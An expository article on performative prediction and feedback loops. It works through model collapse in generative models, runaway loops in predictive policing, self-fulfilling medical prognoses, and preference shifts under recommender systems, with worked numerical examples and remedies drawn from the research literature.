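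The response also has to be linear, or at least of a known shape. Hardt extends the result to clicks whose log-odds are linear in the prediction, provided that the platform trains with the matching loss. But feeds have a limited number of top places, which makes the response jump. Suppose any video with a prediction of at least 1.5 gets a top place, which adds 3 minutes to its watch time. With δ = 1, if two videos both have a signal of 1, the one that starts in a top place settles at a prediction of 2 and keeps its place, while the other settles at 0.5 and never gets one. The platform must also keep showing every video to some viewers, because it learns nothing about a video it never shows.

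The theorem depends most on the assumption that the model never alters the signal, and I expect that assumption to fail first in a video feed.

Suppose viewers' own liking for a video moves a tenth of the way towards the latest prediction in every round. For videos A and B in the table, B's signal then passes A's after two rounds and stays ahead permanently, even with the penalty, because the first model's mistake has changed what viewers like. Even a signal that predictions haven't altered may not measure quality, since it reflects whatever people watch without prompting, which may include videos with misleading titles.

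### Randomising among models

Without assumptions about the response, a stable model may not exist, as in the example of the bank's 0.5 cutoff. Even if one exists, it may be too hard to compute. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding even one stable model is PPAD-hard when the ratio in the lending theorem is well above 1. This means it is at least as hard as a family of fixed-point problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

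In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by letting the operator randomise over a mixture, which is a set of models with a probability for each. The operator draws one model for each prediction, and people respond to that model. The mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the pooled data that the mixture produces.

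Farina and Perdomo use online learning to find a stable mixture. An online learning algorithm chooses a model each round, sees the resulting data and updates. Its regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the single model that, in hindsight, does best on the same data. In a no-regret algorithm, this difference grows more slowly than T. Farina and Perdomo prove that drawing uniformly from the T models such an algorithm deployed gives a mixture that is stable on average to within Regret/T. This holds for any distribution map, including discontinuous ones. Regret guarantees hold even against an adversary who sees the model before choosing the data, and a population that reacts to the model can't do more harm than such an adversary.

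Retraining on all past data, instead of only the latest, is a no-regret algorithm when the loss is strongly convex. In the bank's example with the 0.5 cutoff, retraining on only the latest data alternated between 0 and 1. Retraining on all the data gives a sequence that starts 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43 and approaches 0.5, while the average loss approaches 0.25. In this example, the mixture is both optimal and stable. The result also extends to several platforms that affect the same people. It also covers viewers who react to every model they have encountered, but there the guarantee is about the whole sequence of models.

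Stability still doesn't guarantee a low loss. If the penalty for video A is removed and predictions are limited to between −10 and 10, retraining on all past data reaches 10 in about 30 rounds. It stays there because people then watch for 16 minutes, and 10 is the closest permitted prediction. Nearly all of the mixture is then at 10, so it is close to stable, but its squared error is 36, the highest that any permitted prediction could produce. Farina and Perdomo leave open which conditions would rule this out. Randomising can also give two people with identical records different predictions.

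Retraining may also require too many deployments. Farina and Perdomo's follow-up paper gives a method that needs fewer, but the number still grows with the number of parameters. They prove that no method can do much better for the worst distribution maps when high accuracy is required. Their example is a social media platform that can deploy a new model a few dozen times a year. For a model with a million parameters, the guarantee would require over a million deployments.

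### How rare content disappears

Generative models have a similar loop. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from existing text, and writes by sampling from its predictions. As models write more of the web, later models train on more of their output. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) called the resulting decline "model collapse". In early collapse, a model loses rare content, and in late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and is often much less varied.

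Sampling alone can cause this. Suppose one text in 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and each model is trained on 1,000 texts written by the one before it. Even if every model copies the frequencies in its training data perfectly, there is a 37% chance that none of the first 1,000 generated texts mentions the disease. If none does, the next model gives the disease a probability of zero, and no later model will mention it. Otherwise, its frequency keeps changing at random from one model to the next and can still fall to zero.

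Given enough generations, chance removes every kind of text but one. The probability that a particular kind survives equals its share of the original data, so the rare disease has a 99.9% chance of being lost. Complete collapse can take very long, although rare content disappears much sooner. With 1,000 texts per generation, the expected chance that two randomly chosen texts are of different kinds halves only about every 700 generations. Shumailov and colleagues name two other sources of error that can speed up the process or sometimes offset it: a model may be too simple to represent the data, and training may not find the best fit.

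The test used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and text from Wikipedia. Each generation was a copy of the model fine-tuned on text that the previous generation had written. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real text gave a perplexity of 34. Over nine generations with no real text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When a random 10% of the real text was kept in every generation, it rose only slightly. However, the run without real text trained for five passes over the data and the other for ten, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the real text.

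*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* includes a sample in which successive models continue a prompt about medieval church towers. The first model produces a muddled passage on architecture, but by generation 9 the continuation is a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalising repetition made perplexity worse. The researchers generated text with beam search, which probably contributed to the decline because it favours highly probable continuations and so omits more rare content than random sampling would.

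### Keeping the real data, and adding more

In most of these experiments, each generation's text replaces the text before it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that on the real web, new text is added to old. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size, and they trained the next model from scratch on either the new stories alone or all the stories so far. The error on held-out original stories rose with each generation when new stories replaced old ones, but stayed level or fell when stories accumulated.

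The larger pool of training data doesn't explain this. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced the old data with an equally large pool of purely generated stories, the models still got worse, though more slowly. The "real" stories had come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment tests the effect of keeping the original data, whether or not people wrote it. Accumulation also kept the error roughly constant in a model that generates molecular structures. In a model that generates faces, the error still rose slowly despite accumulation, and details such as glasses disappeared from the pictures.

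They also proved the difference for linear models. A batch of generated data matches, on average, the model that produced it, so only its sampling noise can move the next model. If each batch replaces all earlier data, the full noise is added each time, and after n generations the squared error is about n times that of the first model. If each batch is added to a pool with the earlier data, it makes up only 1/n of the data at generation n and adds only 1/n² as much squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, however many generations there are. If ever larger generated pools replace the earlier data, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows slowly but without limit.

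*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) similarly describes the process as a random walk of the model's parameters and finds that biased estimates speed up collapse.

A bounded error can still be up to 65% higher than the first model's, which explains some of the disagreement over whether accumulation works. In their theory, Gerstgrasser and colleagues count a loop as collapsed only if its error grows without limit. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) stresses that a model trained on the accumulated pool does worse than one trained on the real data alone. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one result that collapse persists even when real and generated data are mixed, and another that accumulation only delays it. Researchers agree more about training with no real data at all. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable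 in that case.

Adding fresh real text can do more than limit the damage. Hardt treats human text as the stable signal. Let P* be the distribution of the next token in human text and P_t the distribution learned by model t. If a share λ of the next training set comes from model t and the rest is fresh human text, then

P_{t+1} = (1 − λ)P* + λP_t,

and every round multiplies the distance to P* by λ. With only 10% human text, the distance falls by half in seven rounds. The human share can even shrink over time, as long as the shares add up to infinity. If they are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the initial error eventually disappears. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of it remains forever.

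If the developer keeps all the old generated text, correction is much slower. If every round adds the same amount of text to the pool, a tenth of it human, the error after t rounds falls in proportion to t^(−0.1), so halving it takes about 1,000 times as many rounds. Hardt assumes unlimited data in each round, which removes the sampling noise that causes collapse, so in his model training on generated text alone leaves the model unchanged. With limited data, a large pool of old text protects against that noise but also preserves the old models' errors.

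### When users' preferences follow the model

Hardt's result relies on human text that models don't affect, but people who write with AI assistance may pick up its tone, vocabulary and opinions. Users also decide which outputs go back into training when they repost or edit the ones they like, or give a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models a loop in which users' choices train the model and the model's output changes what they choose.

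In each round, the model produces several candidates and a user picks one, usually one whose features match the user's current preferences. The next model trains on a mixture in which a share η of the data comes from these picks and the remaining 1 − η is reference data from a fixed real source. The users' preferences then move a fixed fraction of the way towards the average features of the new model's output.

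When training uses only the outputs users pick (η = 1), small preferences compound. Suppose a model makes equal numbers of cat and aeroplane pictures, and users prefer aeroplanes by 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. With many candidates to choose from and the sharpness of choice used in the paper's experiments, each round multiplies the odds of an aeroplane by 1.65. If preferences stay fixed, the share of aeroplanes rises from 50% to 62%, 73%, 82% and 88% over four rounds. The advantage grows as preferences shift towards aeroplanes.

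This process can end with the model producing only one kind of output, which users have come to prefer. Any kind can be the one that remains, depending on where the process starts. Wei and colleagues prove convergence to a particular kind only if it already makes up more than 75% of the output and users' preferences are already close to it. They do not prove that a more even start always leads to a single kind.

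With enough reference data, the system provably has only one equilibrium and reaches it from every starting point. The proof requires η(L_p + 2L_w) < 1, where η is the generated share of the training data, and L_p and L_w bound how strongly the picks respond to changes in the model and in preferences. Even if users choose almost at random, L_p is about 6, so the condition requires at least five sixths of the training data to be reference data. At the sharpness used in the experiments, it would allow only about one generated item in ten billion.

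The experiments suggest that far less reference data is enough. Wei and colleagues used an image generator trained on ten classes of pictures, with a program in place of users. When the generator was retrained only on the program's picks, a starting preference for aeroplanes raised their share from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, while a starting preference for cats raised the share of cats instead. When half of the data were reference pictures, aeroplanes levelled off at around 50%. With 90% reference pictures, all ten classes stayed close to equal under either starting preference. GPT-2, a small language model, showed the same pattern with news topics, although its output was uneven even when it trained only on balanced reference data.

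These runs provide little evidence about preference shift, because preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round, or about 18% over 20 rounds. The researchers attribute the differences between runs to the share of reference data.

At the equilibrium, users' preferences match the average features of the model's output, since otherwise the preferences would still be changing. The system reaches the same equilibrium from every starting point, so users' original preferences have no effect on the result. The reference data, their share and the way users choose determine both the output and the final preferences. For example, if the reference data contain ten equally distinct classes in equal numbers, a user who initially wanted only aeroplanes ends up indifferent between all ten.

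Wei and colleagues use this to let a platform choose its reference data. They wanted to keep each of four classes, all expensive to collect, above 8% of the output. A balanced reference set achieved this when it made up 80% of the training data, but not at 50%. A set weighted towards the four classes achieved it at 33%, for about two thirds of the cost of the 80% balanced set. The platform decides which classes to protect, and the method doesn't account for whether users wanted them.

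## Police patrols and hospital prognoses: predictions that produce their own confirming data

Police discover many offences only by being present, so they miss offences on streets they don't patrol, just as a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Predictive policing software uses past crime records to forecast where crime will happen, and departments send patrols to the places with the highest forecasts. Any offences these patrols discover become new records, but only for the places they were sent to.

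### Patrols that follow the records

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) models this loop as an urn of coloured balls. Each ball represents a recorded incident, and its colour shows whether the incident came from district A or district B. Every day the department draws a ball at random, sends its patrol to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the patrol discovers an incident, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

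Suppose a patrol has a 50% chance of discovering an incident, whichever district it visits. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, A's share of the patrols eventually settles, but every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Half the time, therefore, one district ends up with at least three quarters of the patrols. Early luck matters most, because the first discovery raises a district's share from a half to two thirds, while the thousandth barely changes it.

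A longer history reduces the role of luck but preserves any bias in the old records. If years of heavier policing have left 30 records for A and 10 for B, A's expected share of patrols stays at 75% forever, even though the districts have equal crime. The new data seem to confirm this split, since a district with 75% of the patrols produces about 75% of the new incidents. Every split is stable in the sense used in the lending section. The department could find the mistake by comparing incidents per patrol, which would be one half in both districts.

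Now suppose a patrol discovers an incident 50% of the time in A and 40% of the time in B. Splitting patrols in proportion to the crime rates, 5 to 4, would give A 56% of them. But A would then produce 61% of the new records, a ratio of 25 to 16, because it gets more patrols and each patrol there finds more incidents. In the long run, A gets all the patrols.

This can take a long time. If each district starts with 10 records and the records grow at the expected rate, A's share of patrols reaches 75% after about 6,800 patrols and 90% after about 1.3 million. A department that only wanted to discover the most incidents would be right to send every patrol to A. But the records would eventually show almost none of the crime in B, which has four fifths as much crime as A.

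### The Oakland experiment and a correction

In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated this kind of loop by applying the published algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial policing system, to drug-crime records from Oakland, California. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the forecasts kept sending police to low-income and minority neighbourhoods. Ensign and colleagues then used the Oakland data to compare pairs of districts, with past arrests as the starting records and estimates of drug use as the true crime rates. Patrols increasingly went to one district, until its share of patrols was well above its share of the estimated crime.

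"Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing" proposes counting a smaller share of the incidents from places that patrols were more likely to visit. With two districts, A and B, the department can keep each incident found in A with a probability equal to B's share of the patrols, and vice versa. Suppose 80 patrols find 40 incidents in A, and 20 patrols find 8 in B. The department keeps, on average, 20% of the incidents from A, or 8, and 80% of those from B, or 6.4. The ratio of 8 to 6.4 is 5 to 4, the true ratio of the crime rates. In the Oakland experiment, this correction stopped the runaway loop.

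The department changes only the data that go into the software, so it doesn't need access to the code. But it needs to know how likely each district was to get a patrol, and the method has no data to correct if a district gets none. *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (2024) also notes that the correction is designed for systems trained on arrests and does not address bias from other data.

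### When residents report crime

Residents report incidents whether or not a patrol is nearby. If their reports reflect the true crime rates, then adding them to the urn prevents the patrols from all going to one district. Ensign and colleagues found that such reports weaken the loop but don't remove it completely. For the districts with rates of 50% and 40%, the long-run result depends on how many of the records come from residents:

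| Share of records from residents' reports | A's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 16% | 75.9% |
| 66% | 58.3% |
| 94% | 55.9% |
| 100% | 55.6% |

According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses make about 80% of crime reports, and police on the scene make only about 6%. When 94% of the records come from other sources, A's share in the table is almost exactly right. The runaway loop is therefore mainly a danger for offences that police discover themselves, such as drug possession.

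In defence of their products, PredPol has said that it uses neither arrests nor drug offences, and the makers of HunchLab, a similar product, have said that their crime data come from victims' reports. But victims' reports can also misdirect patrols, as Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) show in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*. If area A has 50 incidents and victims report 40% of them, the police have 20 records. If area B has 40 incidents and victims report 60%, they have 24, so B appears to have more crime.

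Akpinar and colleagues simulated crime in Bogotá, using a survey that asked residents of its 19 urban districts whether they had been victims of crime and whether they had reported it to the police. Forecast hot spots moved away from districts with high crime and low reporting, towards districts where victims reported more. The direction of this bias is hard to guess in advance. In one US study they cite, Black victims of assaults by Black offenders had a reporting rate of 44%, compared with 25–33% for other racial pairings.

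### How far the urn model applies

Semsar and colleagues replayed 300 days of recorded crime in Baltimore. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting any incident there, and in half of the eight settings PredPol also received a random 40% of all incidents as residents' reports. PredPol's patrols became less evenly spread across neighbourhoods in every setting, but the racial gap sometimes narrowed. When the data covered only aggravated assaults, patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods. When it covered all crimes, they shifted towards White neighbourhoods in most settings. Crime patterns changed during the year, so new reports could draw patrols away from earlier hot spots.

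Traditional hot-spot maps, which show where recent crimes cluster, had similar problems, so the loop can arise without machine learning, although PredPol's bias usually grew faster. PredPol also detected more crime on average than the maps did in seven of the eight settings. The simulation treats recorded crime as all the crime there was, so it cannot measure bias that was already in the records.

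The urn model and the Baltimore simulation both assume that patrols don't prevent crime, though that is usually their purpose. Akpinar and colleagues describe a randomised trial in Pittsburgh in which serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in long-standing ones. Officers made only four arrests in 20,000 patrols, so the escalation in arrests that critics predict barely occurred. A trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence of a reduction in crime. If patrols deter crime, recorded crime may fall in the places they visit, which would weaken the runaway loop.

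Another randomised trial found that the racial makeup of arrests did not differ significantly between days when an algorithm chose the patrol locations and days when human analysts did. But as Semsar and colleagues note, the trial did not examine where patrols would concentrate after long use of the algorithm.

### Prognoses that lead to less treatment

Hospitals usually find out what happened to a patient, but not what would have happened with a different treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can therefore harm patients and still test well. In its hypothetical example, a hospital has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, it decides to treat only those whom a model gives a good chance of surviving six months.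 The model gives patients with fast-growing tumours a poor prognosis, but those tumours respond best to radiotherapy.

Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. In the first group, 60% survive six months with or without radiotherapy. In the second, 40% survive with it and 20% without. The model, trained when everyone got radiotherapy, correctly predicts 60% and 40%. The hospital then withholds radiotherapy from the second group, and 20 more patients die within six months.

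Researchers usually test such a model's discrimination, its ability to tell patients who will survive from those who won't. The standard measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Here the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the gap in survival between the two groups has widened from 20 to 40 percentage points.

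A useful model can have the opposite result. Suppose that, out of 100 high-risk and 100 low-risk patients, 40 and 10 would have heart attacks. Doctors previously treated nobody, but now give the high-risk patients a drug that halves their risk. The two groups become more alike, so the AUC falls:

| Use of the model | Bad outcomes before | Bad outcomes after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
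| Radiotherapy only for patients with a good prognosis | 100 deaths | 120 deaths | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Preventive drug for patients at high risk | 50 heart attacks | 30 heart attacks | 0.70 | 0.60 |

A hospital that judged the models by AUC would keep the first and withdraw the second.

### When a prognosis is harmful and self-fulfilling

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a simple setting. The model divides patients into two groups, and the hospital, which previously treated either everyone or no one, now treats only one group. The mix of patients stays the same. If the hospital treats the group with the better prognosis, and treatment doesn't reduce survival in either group, then the model's AUC cannot fall after deployment. Deploying the model harms patients if the hospital stops treating a group that benefited from treatment or starts treating a group that treatment harms.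 Neither condition depends on the model's accuracy before deployment, so high accuracy doesn't prevent harm.

AUC can also rise when a model helps patients. If the hospital had previously treated nobody and began giving a helpful treatment to patients with a good prognosis, their outcomes would improve, widening the gap between them and patients with a poor prognosis. In numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects. They leave more complicated cases, such as models with many features or hospitals that already varied treatment between patients, to later work.

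A calibration check compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies. It would detect a change in the radiotherapy example, where the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours but only 20% survive. But the heart model also loses its calibration, because high-risk patients have half as many heart attacks as predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in this setting, a model can stay calibrated only if deploying it doesn't affect outcomes, either because treatment stays the same or because it changes only for patients on whom it has no effect.

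Retraining the radiotherapy model on the hospital's new records removes even this warning, because the model then predicts 60% and 20%, which are now the correct figures. The hospital continues to withhold treatment from patients with fast-growing tumours, so the predictions continue to come true. The model is calibrated and stable and has a higher AUC than before, but its use leads to 20 additional deaths in every 200 patients.

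*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model used to decide who can have ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If the model predicts that stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure have less than a 10% chance of survival, doctors may stop offering them ECMO. Fewer of these patients may then survive, and if ECMO improves, nobody will find out that it could now save them.

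A prognosis can also block learning without changing the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* includes cases where the prediction affects only how the outcome comes about. For example, a patient who would have died anyway may die after doctors withdraw treatment. This patient's record looks the same as the record of a patient whom treatment would have saved, so doctors cannot learn from it whether they were right to withdraw treatment.

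Not every clinical model carries this risk. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, contrast mortality predictions with predictions of hospital readmission, which can be self-negating because patients flagged as high-risk get extra follow-up care.

### From a pilot to the whole population

Hospitals and other institutions often test a model on a small sample of people before using it on the wider population, but the two groups may respond to its predictions differently. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) derives limits on how much worse a model can do on the population than on the sample. In the worst case, the predictions make themselves true in the sample but false in the population. The paper's example is a route-planning app whose test users in San Francisco behave as predicted, while drivers in the wider Bay Area do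 the opposite.

A prognosis could also produce its own confirming data. If a model predicts a poor outcome, doctors at a pilot hospital might withhold treatment, while doctors elsewhere might treat the patient more intensively. The model would look accurate at the pilot hospital and inaccurate elsewhere, though patients would be better off where it was inaccurate.

Rodemann and colleagues illustrate their limits with records of 60,147 people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012. Two weeks later, at least one feature had changed for 1,816 of them (3%), and the researchers treat these changes as responses to a model that assigns job training. With 95% confidence, the retrained model's loss on the original population exceeds its loss on its own training data by at most 0.30. Of this, 0.01 comes from the limited sample size and 0.29 from the people who changed. Always predicting 50% gives a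 loss of 0.69, so the guarantee is weak even when few people respond. However, 0.30 is a worst-case limit, and the actual difference may be much smaller.

The limit gets looser as more people respond, so an employment agency that helps more job seekers gets weaker guarantees about its model. When the response is unknown, Rodemann and colleagues get the best guarantee by keeping the initial model, trained before anyone had responded, and using the later data only to estimate how many people respond. A larger sample reduces only the 0.01, so it doesn't solve the problem.

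### Checks that don't depend on the model's own data

A police department can choose some patrol locations at random and estimate crime rates from those patrols alone. With 100 random patrols in each of the two districts above, it would expect to find 50 incidents in A and 40 in B, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 400 in each, the expected counts are 200 and 160, a difference much less likely to be due to chance. But random patrols measure only crime that officers can discover, and they don't correct for officers who treat the same behaviour differently in different districts.

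For types of crime that police learn about from victims, a survey of residents can show how many crimes go unreported. The sample must be large enough to give separate rates for each district. The Bogotá survey covers about 10,000 people, whereas the US government publishes results from its much larger survey only for the nation and for urban, suburban and rural areas. Where no local survey exists, *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing an area's reporting pattern with those of similar areas. An unusual pattern would be a reason to investigate, but it would not measure how much crime goes unreported.

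Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial for medical models. The hospital randomly chooses which doctors have access to the model, then compares the average outcomes of the two groups' patients. In the radiotherapy example, 50% of patients would survive under doctors without the model and 40% under doctors with it, so the trial would reveal the harm directly, regardless of the AUC. Comparing survival before and after deployment gives weaker evidence, because other treatments may have changed in the meantime. Yet van Amsterdam and colleagues read US and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI as focusing mostly on predictive performance.

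The doctors without access also provide a held-out group of patients whose records the model has not influenced. Where no such group exists, *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions affected, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prognosis. But these patients may be unusual, because their doctors presumably had a reason to ignore the prediction.

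A hospital can also train a model that predicts each patient's outcome both with and without treatment. For patients with fast-growing tumours, it would predict 40% survival with radiotherapy and 20% without, and for those with slow-growing tumours, 60% either way. The hospital could then spare the second group the side effects without lowering their chance of survival. But it used to treat everyone, so its old records contain no outcomes for untreated patients. It would need a randomised trial, or records from hospitals that treated only some patients, with enough detail to account for why doctors chose those patients.

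## Recommendation and search: how exposure changes users and how the effect is measured

A recommender can change what its users like, so even a complete record of their choices may not show what they would otherwise have chosen. It can do this even if it only predicts what people like now and ranks items accordingly, with no reward for changing anyone.

### When interest feeds on exposure

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes echo chambers from filter bubbles, which people often confuse. In an echo chamber, repeated exposure to an item strengthens or weakens a user's interest in it. In a filter bubble, the system shows the user only a narrow selection. A user who is shown only cookery videos for a year, and whose interest in them doesn't change, is in a filter bubble but not an echo chamber.

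The model represents a user's interest in an item, which can be a single video or a whole category, as a number that is positive for liking and negative for dislike. This number may change whenever the system shows the item. Interest degenerates if its distance from the starting value grows without limit. Under strong degeneracy, interest goes to an extreme and stays there. Weak degeneracy only requires the distance to pass every limit at some time, so interest can move back toward its starting value in between.

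Jiang and colleagues separate the echo chamber from the effects of the system's choices by considering a system that shows the same item forever. In the simplest version, each showing changes a user's interest in the item from μ to (1 + k)μ + b. With b = 0 and k = 0.1, ten showings turn an interest of 1 into about 2.6 and a dislike of −1 into about −2.6. With k = −0.1, both shrink to about a third of their size after ten showings and eventually approach zero, as if the novelty wore off. The same recommendations can therefore make one user's interest extreme and leave another user indifferent if k differs between them.

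When chance also plays a part, weak degeneracy requires only mild conditions. Besides a continuity condition, there must be a threshold such that interest always has a chance of rising when it is at or above the threshold, and a chance of falling when it is at or below it. Even an interest that normally returns to its usual level can meet these conditions if random jumps of any size are possible. It would then, on rare occasions, move very far from that level and come back.

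Strong degeneracy also requires that single steps have a maximum size, and that interest that is already very high or very low keeps moving outwards by at least a fixed amount on average. Strong degeneracy is closer to the popular picture of a feed that pushes people to extremes, and it depends on the reinforcement never fading.

### Exploration and new items

Jiang and colleagues then simulated a system that shows a user five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. The user clicks on a shown item 50% of the time if their interest in it is 0 and 73% of the time if their interest is 1. Each item has a fixed amount, drawn at random between −0.01 and 0.01, that a click adds to the user's interest and the lack of a click subtracts from it.

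The study compared five recommenders. An "oracle" has exact knowledge of the user's interests and shows the current top five items. An "optimal oracle" shows the five items for which the user's interest changes in the largest steps, which also earns the most clicks in the long run. Two standard learning algorithms, UCB and Thompson sampling, estimate each item's appeal from clicks while also trying items whose appeal is still uncertain. The last recommender chooses at random. Interests changed fastest under the optimal oracle, followed by the oracle, Thompson sampling, UCB and random choice. Under all but random choice, the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five. Accurate prediction did not prevent this narrowing, since it happened even under the oracle.

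Jiang and colleagues' rule implies that interest goes to an extreme only for items with a positive step, although they state that it does so for every item in this simulation. If the step is negative, a click lowers interest, which pulls it back towards zero. The user therefore tires of about half of the simulated items.

A small amount of exploration can be worse than none. Small random errors in the oracle's scores sped up degeneration, because they occasionally brought up an item that reinforced itself faster than the user's initial favourites. Larger errors slowed it down.

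A growing pool of items can stop degeneration by limiting how often the user sees any one of them. Over 10,000 steps, the system fills 50,000 recommendation slots. With a fixed pool of 100 items, each one appears 500 times on average. In a second scenario the pool grows to 600 items, which lowers the average to 83, and in a third it grows to 50,100, which lowers it to about one. Random choice stopped the degeneration in the second scenario, and so did UCB apart from a slight upward trend. Thompson sampling stopped it only in the third. Both oracles failed in all three, so new items help only if the system shows them. Even then, a thousand new videos about the same conspiracy theory might affect a viewer like repeated showings of one old video. The model cannot represent this, because it treats interest in each item as independent of the rest.

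### Tastes that move towards or away from what people see

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, let one item affect a person's liking for others. They represent the user's taste p and each item q as arrows of length 1. The user's rating of an item is p·q, the cosine of the angle between the arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. After each recommendation, the new taste points in the direction of

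p + η(p·q)q,

where η sets how impressionable the user is. Taste moves towards an item the user likes and away from one the user dislikes.

If the system keeps recommending one item, the tangent of the angle between the user's taste and the item shrinks by a factor of 1 + η each time. With η = 0.1, a user who starts 80° away from the item has an initial rating of 0.17, which rises to 0.42 after ten recommendations, 0.76 after 20 and 0.99 after 40. A second user who starts at 100°, with a rating of −0.17, moves just as fast in the other direction and reaches −0.99 after 40, so the same recommendations lead two users with similar initial opinions to nearly opposite ones.

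Under these dynamics, high ratings are almost trivial to get. The system can pick any item that the user likes even slightly and repeat it, so a high rating is weak evidence that the item suited the user's original taste. To recommend items people like without changing their taste, Dean and Morgenstern propose mixing items whose pulls away from that taste cancel out. For example, two items, one 30° to each side of the user's taste, both get a rating of 0.87. If the system shows them equally often in random order, the average pull is along the taste the user already has.

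This requires a varied enough set of items and knowledge of the user's original taste, but every recommendation made to learn that taste shifts it a little. Dean and Morgenstern give conditions under which the system can still infer the original taste from the user's reactions. Unlike the growing pool, their remedy lets a system show the same items indefinitely, as long as it balances them. But it depends on the assumed rule for how tastes move, and their paper cites evidence that people quickly tire of very similar recommendations, which is the opposite of what the rule predicts.

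### What memory does to retraining

In both models, a recommender that shows the same items this month as last month gets different clicks, because its users have changed in between. This breaks the assumption behind the distribution map D(θ), that deploying the same model always yields the same data. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace it with a transition map,

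d_t = Tr(d_{t−1}; θ_t),

which gives the new data distribution d_t from the previous one and the deployed model. They assume that moving either the previous distribution or the model by one unit moves the new distribution by at most ε. If ε is below 1, the influence of the past fades. An operator who keeps one model in place then ends up with the same distribution wherever the data started. A stable outcome is now a pair: the model leaves the distribution unchanged, and retraining on that distribution leaves the model unchanged.

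Brown and colleagues prove that retraining in every round converges to a stable pair if ε(1 + β/γ) is below 1, where β and γ again stand for the smoothness and curvature of the loss. Without memory, the condition is that εβ/γ is below 1. For squared loss, where β = γ, memory therefore lowers the limit on ε from 1 to 0.5.

In their example, with ε = 0.6, the next outcome is 1 plus 0.6 times the prediction plus 0.6 times the previous outcome. Without the previous-outcome term, this is the squared-loss example from the lending section, and repeated retraining brings the prediction to 2.5. With that term included, if the prediction and the outcome both start at 1, the next three rounds of retraining give predictions of 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and the predictions keep growing.

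Memory has this effect because it makes a model's eventual influence larger than its immediate influence. In the example, raising the prediction by 1 and holding it there raises the outcome by 0.6 at first, by 0.96 after two rounds and by 1.5 in the end. In general, the eventual response can be as large as ε/(1 − ε). Putting this figure in place of ε in the old condition gives exactly the new one. It also gives the new limit on the distance between stable and optimal models, which is 2Lε/(γ(1 − ε)) instead of 2Lε/γ. (The optimal model is now the one with the lowest loss once the data have settled.)

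An operator can also wait for people to adjust to a new model before retraining. Brown and colleagues simulated this with the Kaggle credit data, using three groups of applicants who learned about a new model at different speeds. At the two lower sensitivities they tried, waiting for the slowest group took fewer retrainings but more time overall.

None of this covers tastes that keep reinforcing themselves. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, showing one item forever makes some people love it and others hate it, depending on their initial tastes, so a fixed recommender does not lead to a single long-run distribution. Under strong degeneracy, interests never settle.

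### Measuring how far a platform can move people

To find out whether real systems behave like these models, researchers have to compare what people do under different versions of the same system. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a quantity for this purpose. Performative power is the largest average change in its participants that a platform could cause with any action from a given set:

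P = sup_{f∈F} (1/|U|) Σ_{u∈U} E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

U is the set of participants and F is the set of possible actions, such as new ranking rules. For a participant u, z(u) is their data under the current system, z_f(u) is what their data would be under action f, and dist measures the difference between the two.

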